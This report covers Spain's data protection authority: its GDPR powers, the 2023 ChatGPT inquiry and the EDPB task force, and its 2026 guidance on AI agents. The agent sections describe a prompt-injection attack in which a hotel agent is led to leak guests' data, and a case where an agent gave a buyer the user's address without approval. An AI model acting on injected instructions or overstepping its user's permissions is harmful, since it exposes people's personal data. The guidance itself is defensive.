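# Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) and its scrutiny of generative AI

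## The agency, its powers and its AI guidance before ChatGPT

The Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), based in Madrid, is the public authority that enforces data protection law in Spain. It mainly enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that since May 2018 has governed how companies and public bodies use information about people. Spain supplemented the GDPR with Organic Law 3/2018, which sets out the agency's organisation and procedures. Apart from the tasks it is preparing to take on under the EU's AI Act, the agency's work on generative AI, including the inquiry into OpenAI that it opened in April 2023, is based on these two laws, both written before products like ChatGPT existed.

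Article 44 of the organic law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2018) classes the agency as an independent administrative authority with its own legal personality, acting independently of the public powers. It deals with the government through the Ministry of Justice, but neither its president nor the deputy takes instructions from anyone. The government nominates both after a public call for candidates and sends its proposal to Congress, where the Justice Committee must ratify it by three fifths or, failing that, by an absolute majority with votes from at least two parliamentary groups. The term is five years, renewable once. The government can end it early only for serious breach of duty, incapacity, incompatibility or a conviction for an intentional crime, and removal on any of the first three grounds also needs parliament's agreement.

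Mar España Martí led the AEPD as director until 2025. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso then became president, and Francisco Pérez Bes took the new post of deputy. According to the AEPD's *Memoria anual 2025*, this was the first change of leadership under the 2018 selection procedure.

The new leadership took over an agency with a fast-growing caseload. According to the AEPD's *Principales hitos de 2025*, people filed a record 30,931 complaints that year, 64% more than in 2024. The agency resolved 29% more complaints than in 2024 with practically the same number of staff, but it still fell behind, closing 76 complaints for every 100 it received, down from 96. Its independence is limited in practice because, although it drafts its own budget, that budget forms part of the general state budget. Spain had not passed a new state budget, so the agency could not create posts that had already been authorised.

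The AEPD imposed 326 fines in 2025, up from 281 in 2024. The average fine was 148,000 euros, so the total was about 48 million. Twelve fines exceeded one million euros. The largest, 10.04 million, was against the airport operator AENA for breaching Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to assess a high-risk use of personal data before starting it.

### The GDPR, with a chatbot as the example

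Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or by combining details. For a chatbot, this covers the user's account and whatever the user types. It also covers the names, biographies and forum posts in the text the developer collected for training. Many of the people in that text will never have used the chatbot.

The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that trains a chatbot and offers it to the public is normally the controller for both activities. A clinic that connects the same model to its appointment system is also a controller for its patients' data, even if it bought the software from somebody else.

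Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. When a chatbot answers a subscriber's question, the company can usually rely on its contract with that subscriber. It has no contract with the people whose writing it scraped from the web, and it can hardly ask them all for consent, so developers tend to rely on legitimate interest. This basis allows a controller to use data without consent if it pursues a lawful interest, it needs the data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Much of the legal argument over training data is about the last condition.

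The accuracy principle obliges controllers to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. This is hard to reconcile with a language model, which generates probable text and can fluently but falsely attribute a crime to a living person. That person has a right of access, which lets them learn what data the company holds and receive a copy, and in certain circumstances a right to have the data erased. A company can meet both requests in a customer database by looking up the person's row, but a trained model usually has no such row.

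Public bodies must also tell people clearly who uses personal data, for what purpose and on what legal basis, according to the AEPD's *Novedades para los ciudadanos*, a note on the 2018 law. The GDPR puts a similar duty on private companies.

### From complaint to decision

Most cases begin with a complaint. The agency can also open cases on its own initiative, but it rarely does. Of the 32,063 new cases in 2025, it opened 14 this way, 1,118 were cross-border cases, and the rest were complaints.

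The agency must first check whether it is competent to handle the case and whether the case crosses borders. It then decides whether to admit the complaint. It rejects complaints that have nothing to do with data protection, that are abusive or plainly unfounded, or that offer no reasonable sign of an infringement. It may also ask the company or its data protection officer to respond to the complaint, and if the company shows that it has fixed the problem, the case can end there. The agency has three months to tell the complainant whether it has admitted the complaint, and if it doesn't, the complaint goes forward.

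The next stage is the preliminary investigation (*actuaciones previas de investigación*), in which inspectors establish the facts before the agency decides whether to bring proceedings. This stage is generally optional, but Article 67 requires it where mass traffic in personal data needs investigating. The inspectors can demand documents, copy data, examine hardware and software, and make the company run its programs, which is useful when the program is an AI model. Since 2023 they can also work by video link if the company agrees.

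Article 67 limits preliminary investigations to eighteen months. The period starts when the agency admits the complaint or, if it acts on its own initiative, decides to investigate. The limit was twelve months until May 2023, when it was raised by Law 11/2023, an omnibus statute published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023) on 9 May. The same law extended the limit for sanction proceedings from nine months to twelve, as the law firm ECIJA noted in *Novedades en la LOPDGDD, en la LSSICE y en la accesibilidad* (2023). The law's only transitional provision concerns the accessibility of products and services, so it has no express transitional rule for investigations already under way, such as the OpenAI inquiry, which was then a few weeks old.

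Article 64.5 also automatically suspends the eighteen-month limit while the agency waits for information, assistance or a mandatory ruling that it must seek under the GDPR from an EU body or another member state's authority. An investigation that relies heavily on such requests can therefore last well beyond eighteen months without breaching the limit, and an outsider who knows only the opening date cannot work out when the limit expires.

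If the facts warrant it, the president opens sanction proceedings with a decision that identifies the party, the conduct, the suspected infringement and the possible penalty. The agency then has twelve months to reach a final decision, subject to the same suspensions, or the case lapses. The company can challenge the final decision directly before the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid. The agency must publish decisions that end sanction proceedings and those that shelve a preliminary investigation.

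In 2025, 62% of the AEPD's investigations led to proceedings, up from 53% in 2024, after the agency revised its criteria so that inspectors could concentrate on complex, high-impact cases. Investigations also took 55% longer on average, which the AEPD attributes to harder cases and more of them.

### Warnings, orders and fines

The agency's powers under the GDPR include warnings, orders and fines. It can issue a warning (*advertencia*) when an organisation's planned use of data is likely to break the law. A warning carries no penalty, and the organisation may go ahead at its own risk. An order obliges a controller to take a step such as answering an access request, changing a practice by a given date or stopping all use of the data. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

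An *apercibimiento* is a reprimand for conduct that has already taken place, though English speakers often translate it as "warning" as well. It used to count as a sanction, but since Law 11/2023 it has been a non-punitive corrective measure. The agency can now issue it, together with an order to fix the problem, in a separate procedure that lasts no more than six months. ECIJA reported the agency's reasoning that a lighter procedure would let it answer complaints faster.

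If the risk is serious, the agency can act in the first months of a case, before a final decision. Article 69 allows it to take provisional measures during a preliminary investigation, provided that it gives reasons and keeps the measures proportionate. If continued use of the data would gravely harm people's rights, the agency can order the controller to block the data and stop processing them, and it can immobilise the data if the controller disobeys.

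### Which country investigates

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop rule, a company that operates across the EU usually has one lead authority, which is the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. The main establishment is in principle the company's central administration in the Union, but if another EU office makes the decisions about personal data, it is that office. If a user in Seville complains about a company that runs its European business from Dublin, the AEPD must forward the complaint to the Irish authority and provisionally close its own file.

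When a foreign regulator leads a case, the AEPD stays involved as an authority concerned, acting as the link between the complainant and that regulator and taking part in the final decision. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which they coordinate, can settle the dispute with a binding ruling. The AEPD usually has this supporting role. In 2025 it recorded 419 cross-border cases as an authority concerned and 47 as lead. The AEPD says cross-border cases are few compared with domestic ones but slow, because all the authorities involved have to reach consensus.

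The rule applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. A company without one must still obey the GDPR if it offers its services to people there, but it has no lead authority. Each national authority is competent on its own territory, so the Italian, French and Spanish regulators can each investigate the same chatbot and reach their own conclusions. Such a company normally has to appoint a representative in the EU. Spanish law makes that representative subject to its sanctions regime, but appointing one does not give the company a lead authority. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT reached European users.

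### The AI guides of 2020 and 2021

In February 2020 the AEPD published a guide whose title translates as "GDPR compliance of processing that embeds artificial intelligence: an introduction". The agency wrote it for controllers, as the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Protección de datos e inteligencia artificial* (2020) notes. The guide starts from the premise that using an AI component does not change who is responsible for the data.

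In its guide, the agency asked controllers to first work out who plays which role. One firm may develop a model, another sell it and a third use it on its customers, and each needs to know which operations it is a controller for. Controllers then had to give people adequate information. Where a system makes automated decisions about someone, the GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency suggested that this might include the data used in the decision and their relative weight, the system's error rates, and whether a qualified human supervises it. Publishing source code would not meet the requirement, since few people could understand it. Controllers also had to adopt technical and organisational measures against the risks of AI.

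The EFDPO, a European federation of data protection officers, dates the second guide to 12 January 2021. It explained how an auditor could check that controllers had done what the first guide advised. It listed controls for the auditor to choose from according to the risk of the system. The first controls concern identification, such as whether the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI components, with versions and a responsible person for each. Others cover the component's purpose and proportionality, how its makers developed it, the origin and quality of the data, including checks for bias, and the testing of its accuracy, robustness and security. For controllers, following the guide meant keeping evidence from the design stage onwards, because an auditor cannot check a training set that the developer never documented.

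Both guides fit a bank's credit model or a hospital's triage tool better than a general chatbot. The controls on purpose and proportionality assume that the controller can say what the system is for and whose data it needs. That is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the public web, for uses that the developer's customers will think of later.

The guides also left companies to do most of the work of assessing their own data processing. In an instruction on its advisory role, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2021), the agency explained that the GDPR makes it chiefly a supervisor and does not make it responsible for answering controllers' queries. Controllers must determine what processing their activity involves and assess the risks themselves, with the help of their data protection officers, lawyers or consultants. The agency relaxed this position slightly in 2025,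 when it began to take consultations of "high strategic value", so that an organisation with a well-framed question can learn the agency's view before it faces a possible sanction.

The legal weight of the AEPD's guides is not entirely clear. The agency's president can issue circulars, which become binding once published in the state gazette, and binding directives after a preventive audit of a sector. The AI guides are neither, so a controller does not break a rule just by ignoring one, though an inspector may well ask for an explanation. One of the 115 actions in the agency's 2026 action plan is to define how binding its guides are and what effect they have in sanction proceedings (AEPD, 2026).

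## The ChatGPT inquiry and the European task force, from April 2023

The AEPD's inquiry into OpenAI came two weeks after Italy took action against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a bug in the chatbot caused a data breach involving users' conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press and opened a case on its own initiative, according to its eventual decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. After OpenAI offered to cooperate, the Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend the ban and ordered a set of measures instead. The company had until 30 April to let people correct their data, introduce an age check that could keep out children under 13, and review its legal basis for training on personal data, according to Blocman's *ChatGPT scrutinised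 by data protection agencies* (2023).

The AEPD asked the EDPB in the week of 3 April, between the two Italian orders, to discuss ChatGPT at its next plenary meeting. The AEPD confirmed the request to the press on 11 April, as Reuters reported in *Spain's data regulator asks EU data protection committee to evaluate ChatGPT issues*. A spokesperson said the aim was "harmonised actions" under the GDPR, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI did not yet have a lead authority, so the national authorities were not otherwise obliged to act together.

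On 13 April the AEPD announced that it had opened a preliminary investigation into OpenAI, and the EDPB created a task force on ChatGPT the same day. The AEPD acted on its own initiative, which it seldom does. It referred to a "possible breach of the rules" and added that it supported innovative technologies such as AI if they fully respected the law, as Telecinco reported in *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023). It did not say which rule OpenAI might have broken, or whether its concern was the training data, the March data breach or the false statements that ChatGPT sometimes makes about people.

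OpenAI faced no restriction or ban in Spain, as Silicon noted in *AEPD Opens Investigation into ChatGPT for Data Protection Violations*. The AEPD could have imposed provisional measures, but its inspectors had only just begun to gather facts.

### Who prompted the task force

CECU (2023), a Spanish consumer federation, credited the AEPD with the task force, saying that the agency had taken the matter to the plenary and the EDPB had set up the group "as a result". According to *Spain's data protection agency investigating ChatGPT creators OpenAI* (Catalan News, 2023), the AEPD said only that it had requested the discussion the week before, because a service with such a large potential effect on people's rights needed coordinated action.

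The EDPB's records suggest that Italy's action prompted the task force. The agenda for the meeting (EDPB, 2023) lists ChatGPT once, under any other business, as an update from the Italian authority. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the Italians described their action, and the members discussed how to exchange information and enforce the GDPR consistently in such cases. The members then decided to launch the task force and agreed to prepare a mandate for one of their expert subgroups to work on generative AI. The minutes mention Spain only in the attendance list. The press release (EDPB, 2023) mentions Italy's enforcement action but not Spain's request.

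Spain may still have influenced the creation of the task force. The EDPB treated the discussion as confidential, so the minutes would not show who argued for what, and the AEPD's request may have helped to get ChatGPT onto the agenda. But the AEPD made it only after Italy had acted, and *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023) describes the Italian measures as the background to the request. Spain did ask for a common European response before the EDPB agreed on one, but there is no good evidence that its involvement was necessary for the task force to exist.

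### The task force's report of May 2024

The task force's members exchanged information and tried to agree on how to interpret the GDPR. The task force could not investigate or fine anyone, and each authority kept control of its own case. The members set out their shared positions in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, published on 23 May 2024.

The authorities first divided ChatGPT's use of personal data into five stages, because OpenAI needs a legal basis for each:

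- collecting training data, by scraping websites or reusing existing datasets
- filtering and preparing the data
- training the model
- receiving users' prompts and generating answers
- using those prompts for further training

The first three stages may affect anyone whose name appears on a web page, even people who have never dealt with OpenAI. The last two begin with someone who has chosen to use the service and can read a notice.

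OpenAI relies on legitimate interest both for scraping the web and for training on what users type or upload, as the law firm Ashurst explained in *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*. The task force did not decide whether OpenAI may do so, but it said that good safeguards could tip the balance in a developer's favour. These include setting precise criteria for what is collected, excluding sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising scraped personal data before training. DailyAI quoted the task force's view that OpenAI must prove that such measures work.

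The task force was stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions. The GDPR allows a company to use these data if the person has "manifestly" made them public. The task force stressed that appearing on an open web page is not enough, because the person must have clearly intended to make the data public. Nobody can check this case by case at the scale of web scraping, so the task force emphasized filtering.

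The task force said that fairness does not allow OpenAI to shift its own risks onto users. For example, OpenAI could not use its terms to make users responsible for the personal data they type in. If people can enter anything they like into a chatbot, the company has to expect that some will enter other people's data.

The transparency rules differ for scraped data and for prompts. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from another source, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The task force accepted that this exception might cover web scraping if OpenAI met its conditions. It saw no such difficulty in informing users, and OpenAI must tell them that it may train on their prompts.

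The task force came closest to a finding against OpenAI on accuracy, because users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about real people as true. The authorities wanted OpenAI to tell users explicitly that the text may be biased or made up. They said such notices help prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). They did not say what would be sufficient.

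People have a right to have false data corrected, but when OpenAI cannot correct an error for technical reasons, it suggests that they ask for erasure instead. GRIP, in *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, took this to mean that people may be able to stop ChatGPT from repeating a falsehood but not get it to give the right answer. That may be enough for someone whom the chatbot has wrongly described as a criminal, but it is less useful to someone who wants it to give their correct date of birth. The task force insisted that people must be able to exercise their rights easily, but it did not settle whether OpenAI may offer erasure in place of correction.

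The authorities also drew up a common questionnaire so that those investigating OpenAI could ask the same questions and compare the answers. They published it as an annex containing five pages of very detailed questions. The Irish law firm Philip Lee recommended it to other AI developers as an insight into how regulators might approach them.

The task force's report has limited legal force. The task force called its positions "preliminary views", and they do not prejudge what each authority may conclude in its own investigation, according to the summary reposted in PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). To fine OpenAI, the AEPD would still have had to establish the facts and bring proceedings under Spanish law.

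In December 2024, the EDPB addressed some of the open questions in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) had requested the opinion while Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts was on hold, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Such an opinion carries more weight than a task force report because the EDPB can issue a binding ruling if an authority does not follow it.

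The EDPB first rejected, as a general rule, the argument that a trained model contains no personal data because it holds only numbers. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of identifying people from it or extracting their data through prompts is insignificant, and the developer must be able to show this. The EDPB also confirmed that legitimate interest can be a valid basis for developing and using a model if the company passes the usual test.

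The opinion also addressed models that developers had trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, the original breach may make later uses unlawful too, and a company that adopts someone else's model should check how the developer built it. If the developer has since made the model anonymous, the breach does not make later uses unlawful. Regulators must judge nearly all of this case by case, so the opinion did not settle whether ChatGPT is lawful. In 2026, the AEPD's president, Lorenzo Cotino, was still calling for clearer rules on training data.

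### OpenAI's move to Ireland and the Italian fine

By the time the task force reported, the Irish DPC had become OpenAI's lead authority. According to the company's submissions to the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), it had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, a few days after the data breach and just before the Italian ban. It opened a Dublin office that September and then told European users that the subsidiary would become the controller of their data on 15 February 2024, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. On that date the DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and, under the one-stop shop rule, took the lead in the company's cross-border cases.

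It was less clear which authority should handle OpenAI's conduct before then. The task force left the national inquiries into that period open, but noted in a footnote that authorities should transfer pending cases to the lead authority if the infringement was continuing. A failure to report a data breach in March 2023 is over once the deadline has passed, but it is harder to say when unlawful training ends, because a company may go on using the model and feeding it new data.

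The Garante relied on this distinction. It sent what it saw as continuing infringements to Ireland, kept those it considered complete before 15 February 2024, and fined OpenAI 15 million euros for them. The decision was dated 2 November 2024 and made public in December. The Garante held that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training its models, had informed people poorly and had no system for checking users' ages. It also penalised the company for not running an information campaign ordered in April 2023, and ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The Garante took account of OpenAI's cooperative attitude when it set the fine, according to Garante Privacy (2024).

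OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled it because the Garante was no longer competent when it adopted it. Both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that establish themselves in the EU while a case is under way. The EDPB had written that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the Garante concluded that finished ones stayed with the national authority. The judge took "mainly" to mean "not only". In her view, an open case moves to the new lead authority at any point before a final decision, whether or not the infringement is over. Otherwise, she reasoned, an authority would have to examine the substance of a case to find out whether it was entitled to do so, and two authorities could end up with parts of the same case, as happened here.

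On this reading, national authorities could pursue almost none of OpenAI's conduct from before February 2024 unless they had already reached a final decision. Italy's case fell under none of the narrow exceptions the court listed, which cover cases that substantially affect people in only one country, urgent provisional measures, and cases that the lead authority declines to handle.

The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in an analysis that PPC Land covered in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Its judgment is a first-instance ruling and does not bind Spanish authorities or courts. In March 2026, the full reasoning was still unpublished and the Garante had not yet said whether it would appeal.

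Complaints about OpenAI that reach Ireland have been slow to produce results. In April 2024 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority about inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of access to the data behind them. That September the Austrian authority decided it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed it to a complaint-handling unit. Some nineteen months after the complaint, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* case page showed no further steps and still listed the case as pending.

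The DPC has moved faster elsewhere. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its training plans for nearly a year, and that August it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within weeks, X agreed to stop. But both cases involved current or planned training, whereas much of the OpenAI matter concerns models the company trained long before it had an Irish office.

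### What became of the Spanish file

No outcome of the AEPD's inquiry appears to be public, and no AEPD decision against OpenAI is known. In May 2023 the agency discussed ChatGPT with the Catalan, Basque and Andalusian data protection authorities, according to its *Memoria anual 2023*. It also joined an online briefing on the chatbot as part of a joint action by the network of Ibero-American authorities. Neither event shows what the AEPD's inspectors asked OpenAI or found. Digital Policy Alert's *Spanish Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices*, an undated entry in a database of regulatory action, records only the announcement of 13 April 2023 and lists the status as "under deliberation". The Cross-Border Data Forum article, published in March 2026, found that no European authority other than Italy's had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's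 launch period.

The most likely explanation is that the AEPD sent the file to Ireland. The Rome court noted, without naming them, that other authorities had handed their OpenAI investigations to the DPC. Spanish law provides for such a transfer, as the AEPD explained in an unrelated cross-border decision. The agency must notify any complainant, but an inquiry it opens on its own initiative has none, so a transfer could easily have gone unnoticed.

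The other possibilities fit less well or are harder to check. If the AEPD had permanently shelved the investigation, it should have published the decision. If it let the file lapse, that probably happened around October 2024, eighteen months after the announcement, though requests to other authorities may have paused the time limit. In theory, the case could still be open.

The Cross-Border Data Forum article criticizes the overall European record, contrasting the steady flow of guidance on AI training with the near absence of formal enforcement. It recounts that, shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another EU authority said that authority's own OpenAI decision was ready and would appear imminently, but the decision never appeared. The article acknowledges that OpenAI's move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen several national cases, but also raises the question of whether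 the political mood against regulating AI has affected regulators.

Jurisdiction is a good explanation for why the AEPD did not fine OpenAI. The AEPD had ten months between opening its inquiry and OpenAI's move to Ireland, which is not long for an investigation of this size, and a Spanish fine imposed after the move would have been open to the same challenge that defeated Italy's. But jurisdiction does not explain why the inquiry produced so few visible results in those ten months. The Garante's temporary ban led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks, and the AEPD also had the power to order provisional measures. Jurisdiction does not explain the AEPD's silence since then either, because the AEPD could confirm that it had sent the file to Dublin without disclosing anything in it.

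## Guidance and warnings on generative AI and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

The AEPD continued to publish advice on generative AI while the OpenAI inquiry produced nothing public. Some of this advice was short and aimed at the general public. A March 2025 note dealt with misconceptions about AI, and an April 2025 note dealt with the trend of turning photographs into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Someone who uploads a group photo for this purpose sends everyone's face to the company that runs the image generator, probably without asking the others in the photo.

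In its February 2026 bulletin, the AEPD (2026) returned to the subject and drew attention to images and videos that show other people, even in seemingly trivial contexts. The same issue included a post on the data protection implications of AI voice transcription. Two months later, the AEPD (2026) gave readers a simulated deepfake, with recommendations to follow before creating or sharing such content.

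### The February 2026 guidance on AI agents

The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a 71-page document for organisations that use AI agents to handle personal data. It came out on 18 February, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The AEPD document does not cover private use at home or the development of language models.

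The AEPD defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a prompt and stops, an agent splits a task into steps, picks a tool for each one, reads the result and carries on. It may also start work without a prompt. The agency lists six characteristics that agents have to varying degrees: autonomy, perception of their environment, the ability to act, proactivity, planning and memory. It adds that an agent "learns" by storing information in its memory, without retraining the language model.

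The agency treats an agent as a means of carrying out a task, not as a purpose in itself. Its example is an agent that finds a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks exchange rates and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee the itinerary. An office assistant or a travel agency would use the same data, so the basic questions about purpose and legal basis are the same. To avoid the "technological fog" that the mere mention of agents can cause, the AEPD advises controllers to answer those questions first as if people were doing the work, then consider what the agent changes.

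### Tools, memory and logs

An AI agent changes where data go, because whenever it calls an outside service, it sends out a partial result that may contain personal data and that the user may never see. It may also collect too much data. The AEPD warns that "deep research" agents, which can go through hundreds of websites on their own, could compile detailed reports on individuals without any legal basis.

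Errors can also build up from one step to the next. In one of the agency's examples, an agent sends a badly written query to a database, receives an incomplete record about a person, treats it as complete and then takes the wrong action.

An agent's working memory holds the context of the current task and may also keep information between sessions, including a constantly updated profile of the user. The system and the services it uses also keep activity logs. If an organisation uses one agent for several purposes and puts everything in a single store, data from a customer complaint could turn up in an unrelated task, or the agent could reuse a password that someone gave it for something else. The AEPD therefore suggests dividing the memory by purpose and, where necessary, by case and user.

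Logs are harder to deal with because they can both protect and harm privacy. An organisation needs them to find out what an agent did, but they can also amount to close surveillance of the employees who use it. When several tasks rely on the same language model, its logs may combine personal data from all of them. The agency suggests that such shared components keep almost no content and that the controller keep a separate log for each task. People still have rights of access, correction and erasure over their data in memory and logs, so the controller must be able to find it.

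### Who is responsible, with a worked example

An organisation that uses an agent for its own purposes is the controller, however autonomous the agent is. Other companies may be processors, which handle personal data on a controller's behalf. The AEPD determines each company's role by what data it receives and why. A service that receives no personal data and cannot link a request to a user has no data protection role. A language model provider that receives customers' data to help with the agent's task is a processor. A company that receives data for its own purposes, such as an insurer that gets treatment costs from a clinic, is a separate controller.

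The following example applies these criteria to a hotel whose agent answers guests' emails and books taxis.

| Step | Data flow | The hotel's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A guest asks for an airport taxi for herself and her husband, who uses a wheelchair | The agent reads data about both people, including his health | Inform guests about the use of their data; have a legal basis and a GDPR exception for health data |
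| The agent plans the task with an outside language model | Text from the email goes to the model's provider, a processor | Sign a processing contract; check for transfers outside the EU and reuse of the data; remove names the model does not need |
| The agent looks up the reservation | Guest data pass from the booking system to the agent | Limit its access to that reservation |
| The agent checks when the flight lands | The flight number goes to a timetable service, which has no role if it cannot link the query to the guest | Send no name or account identifier |
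| The agent books the taxi | The name, time and need for an accessible car go to the taxi company, probably a separate controller | Leave out any other health details; have an employee approve the booking |
| The agent confirms the booking | Details remain in its memory and in several companies' logs | Set deletion dates; be able to answer requests for access or erasure |

The model provider might also want to use the guest's email to train its models. The AEPD says such further uses may be legitimate, but the hotel must look into them before choosing the service. The hotel must also document the data flows and each company's role.

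The employee's approval also matters for security. The AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2", a rule for web browsers that Meta and others have adapted to agents. Under this rule, an agent should never do all three of the following without human supervision: process unchecked input, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The agency's example of a forbidden combination is an agent that answers emails automatically and has unrestricted access to the user's files.

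The hotel's agent would have the same problem if it worked alone. It reads messages from strangers, opens guest records and makes bookings. An attacker could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email that make the agent send out other guests' details. The hotel can reduce the risk by having staff approve the agent's actions, by letting only trustworthy messages reach it, or by keeping it away from sensitive data. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum for cybersecurity. An agent that follows it could still use outdated information or more data than it needs.

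### When an agent makes an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a system makes without real human involvement, if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards. Much of what AI agents do has effects too minor for Article 22 to apply. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries that match their declared interests.

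A decision may be significant if it could seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting effect, or exclude or discriminate against them. Booking the taxi would not normally meet this test. Article 22 would be much more likely to apply if the hotel let its agent reject guests because of a predicted risk of non-payment. Even when Article 22 does not apply, the controller must manage the risks of automated actions, such as an email that discloses personal data to the wrong person.

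The AEPD says meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer with the authority to change the outcome, suitable training, independence from pressure, and enough information and time for each case. An employee who has a few seconds to approve each recommendation would be unlikely to meet this standard. The agency also warns organisations not to blame the reviewer for failures caused by a badly designed system.

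### The safeguards

The AEPD lists dozens of possible measures and tells controllers to choose among them based on evidence, because simply accumulating measures would be "security theatre". Many measures limit what the agent can access. The controller should decide which data and services each task requires, keep a list of approved tools, and give the agent only the permissions it needs. The controller should also set retention periods for the agent's memory and consider turning off long-term memory for risky tasks.

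Other measures limit what the agent can do alone. The controller must choose and justify the degree of autonomy, which can range from only proposing actions to acting while a person observes. The agency wants human approval for high-impact actions and for those that are hard to undo, such as making payments, deleting data permanently or sending messages. It suggests automatic cut-offs that stop an agent caught in a loop or accessing massive amounts of data. It also recommends running a fixed set of tests with known correct results, so the controller can see whether a supplier's update has changed the agent's behaviour.

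Whether using an AI agent requires a formal data protection impact assessment depends on the task and the type of agent. A controller that already has an assessment should review it when it introduces an agent.

This advice is demanding for a small business. A hotel that buys a ready-made agent may have no control over the supplier's logs, updates or memory settings. The AEPD expects controllers in this position to examine the contract and consider alternatives, and to redesign the agent or choose another if it would transfer data abroad without adequate guarantees. Suitable alternatives may not be available. The agency calls its document an introductory study and does not say which combination of measures would be enough for an ordinary agent.

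The AEPD says that irrationally rejecting AI agents can be as harmful as uncritically accepting them, and that agents can improve privacy. For example, an agent could monitor changes to the terms of an organisation's online suppliers, or give a human decision-maker anonymised information to reduce bias.

### Advice to people who use agents

In October 2026, the AEPD published *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a ten-point guide for private users whose slogan translates as "Let AI act for you, not without you". Europa Press covered the guide on 27 October in *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). The AEPD suggests asking five questions before delegating a task: what the agent can see, what it can remember, what it can do in the user's name, where it sends the data, and whether it affects anyone else.

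The agency advises people to choose services that clearly identify the company behind them and allow users to enforce their rights in the EU. It prefers assistants that process data on the user's own device. It recommends that users give an agent access to one folder or calendar where possible, rather than the whole account, and that they let it read data but require their approval before it changes or deletes anything. It also advises against typing passwords, verification codes or card numbers into the conversation. The AEPD warns that data used to develop AI models may be difficult to remove later.

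The rest of the advice is about keeping control of the agent. In one case the agency mentions, described by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *西班牙發布 AI 代理人指南 強調用戶安全與權責*, an agent completed a sale and gave the buyer the user's address without the user's explicit approval. The AEPD recommends limiting whom an agent can write to and how much it can spend, and avoiding general "always allow" permissions. It says no protection can completely rule out prompt injection, so the best defence is to limit what a deceived agent could do. It also reminds users that their consent does not entitle the agent to freely use the data of people in their inbox or address book.

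Users can follow the guide's advice to limit access only if the service offers that option. If it doesn't, the AEPD suggests they consider whether the task justifies connecting the service at all.

### The first reported breach involving an AI agent

In September 2026 the agency reported that it had received its first notification of a data breach caused by an attack using an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched for vulnerabilities and logged in. The February guidance deals mainly with different problems, in which an organisation's own agent leaks data or an outsider takes control of it.

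The attack may not have been the first of its kind on a Spanish organisation, since a victim cannot always tell whether a person or an AI agent broke in. Breaches were already common. In 2025, organisations sent more than 200 million notices to people affected by high-risk breaches, about four for every person in Spain.

### The agency's own use of generative AI

The AEPD uses generative AI itself, under a policy it adopted in November 2025 and supplemented with an implementation annex in December. The *Política general para el uso de IA generativa en procesos administrativos* refers to the "AI first" approach of the agency's 2025-2030 strategic plan, which promotes safe and responsible use of AI wherever possible. The policy has separate procedures for proposing a use, designing and deploying it, handling incidents and supervising the policy itself.

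In a January summary, the AEPD (2026) says that uses involving personal, sensitive or confidential information should preferably run on internal systems. It also commits to using no more personal data than necessary and to updating impact assessments when a system changes significantly. It asks much the same of others, but as a regulator that holds thousands of complaint files, it has a particularly strong reason to keep them away from outside providers.

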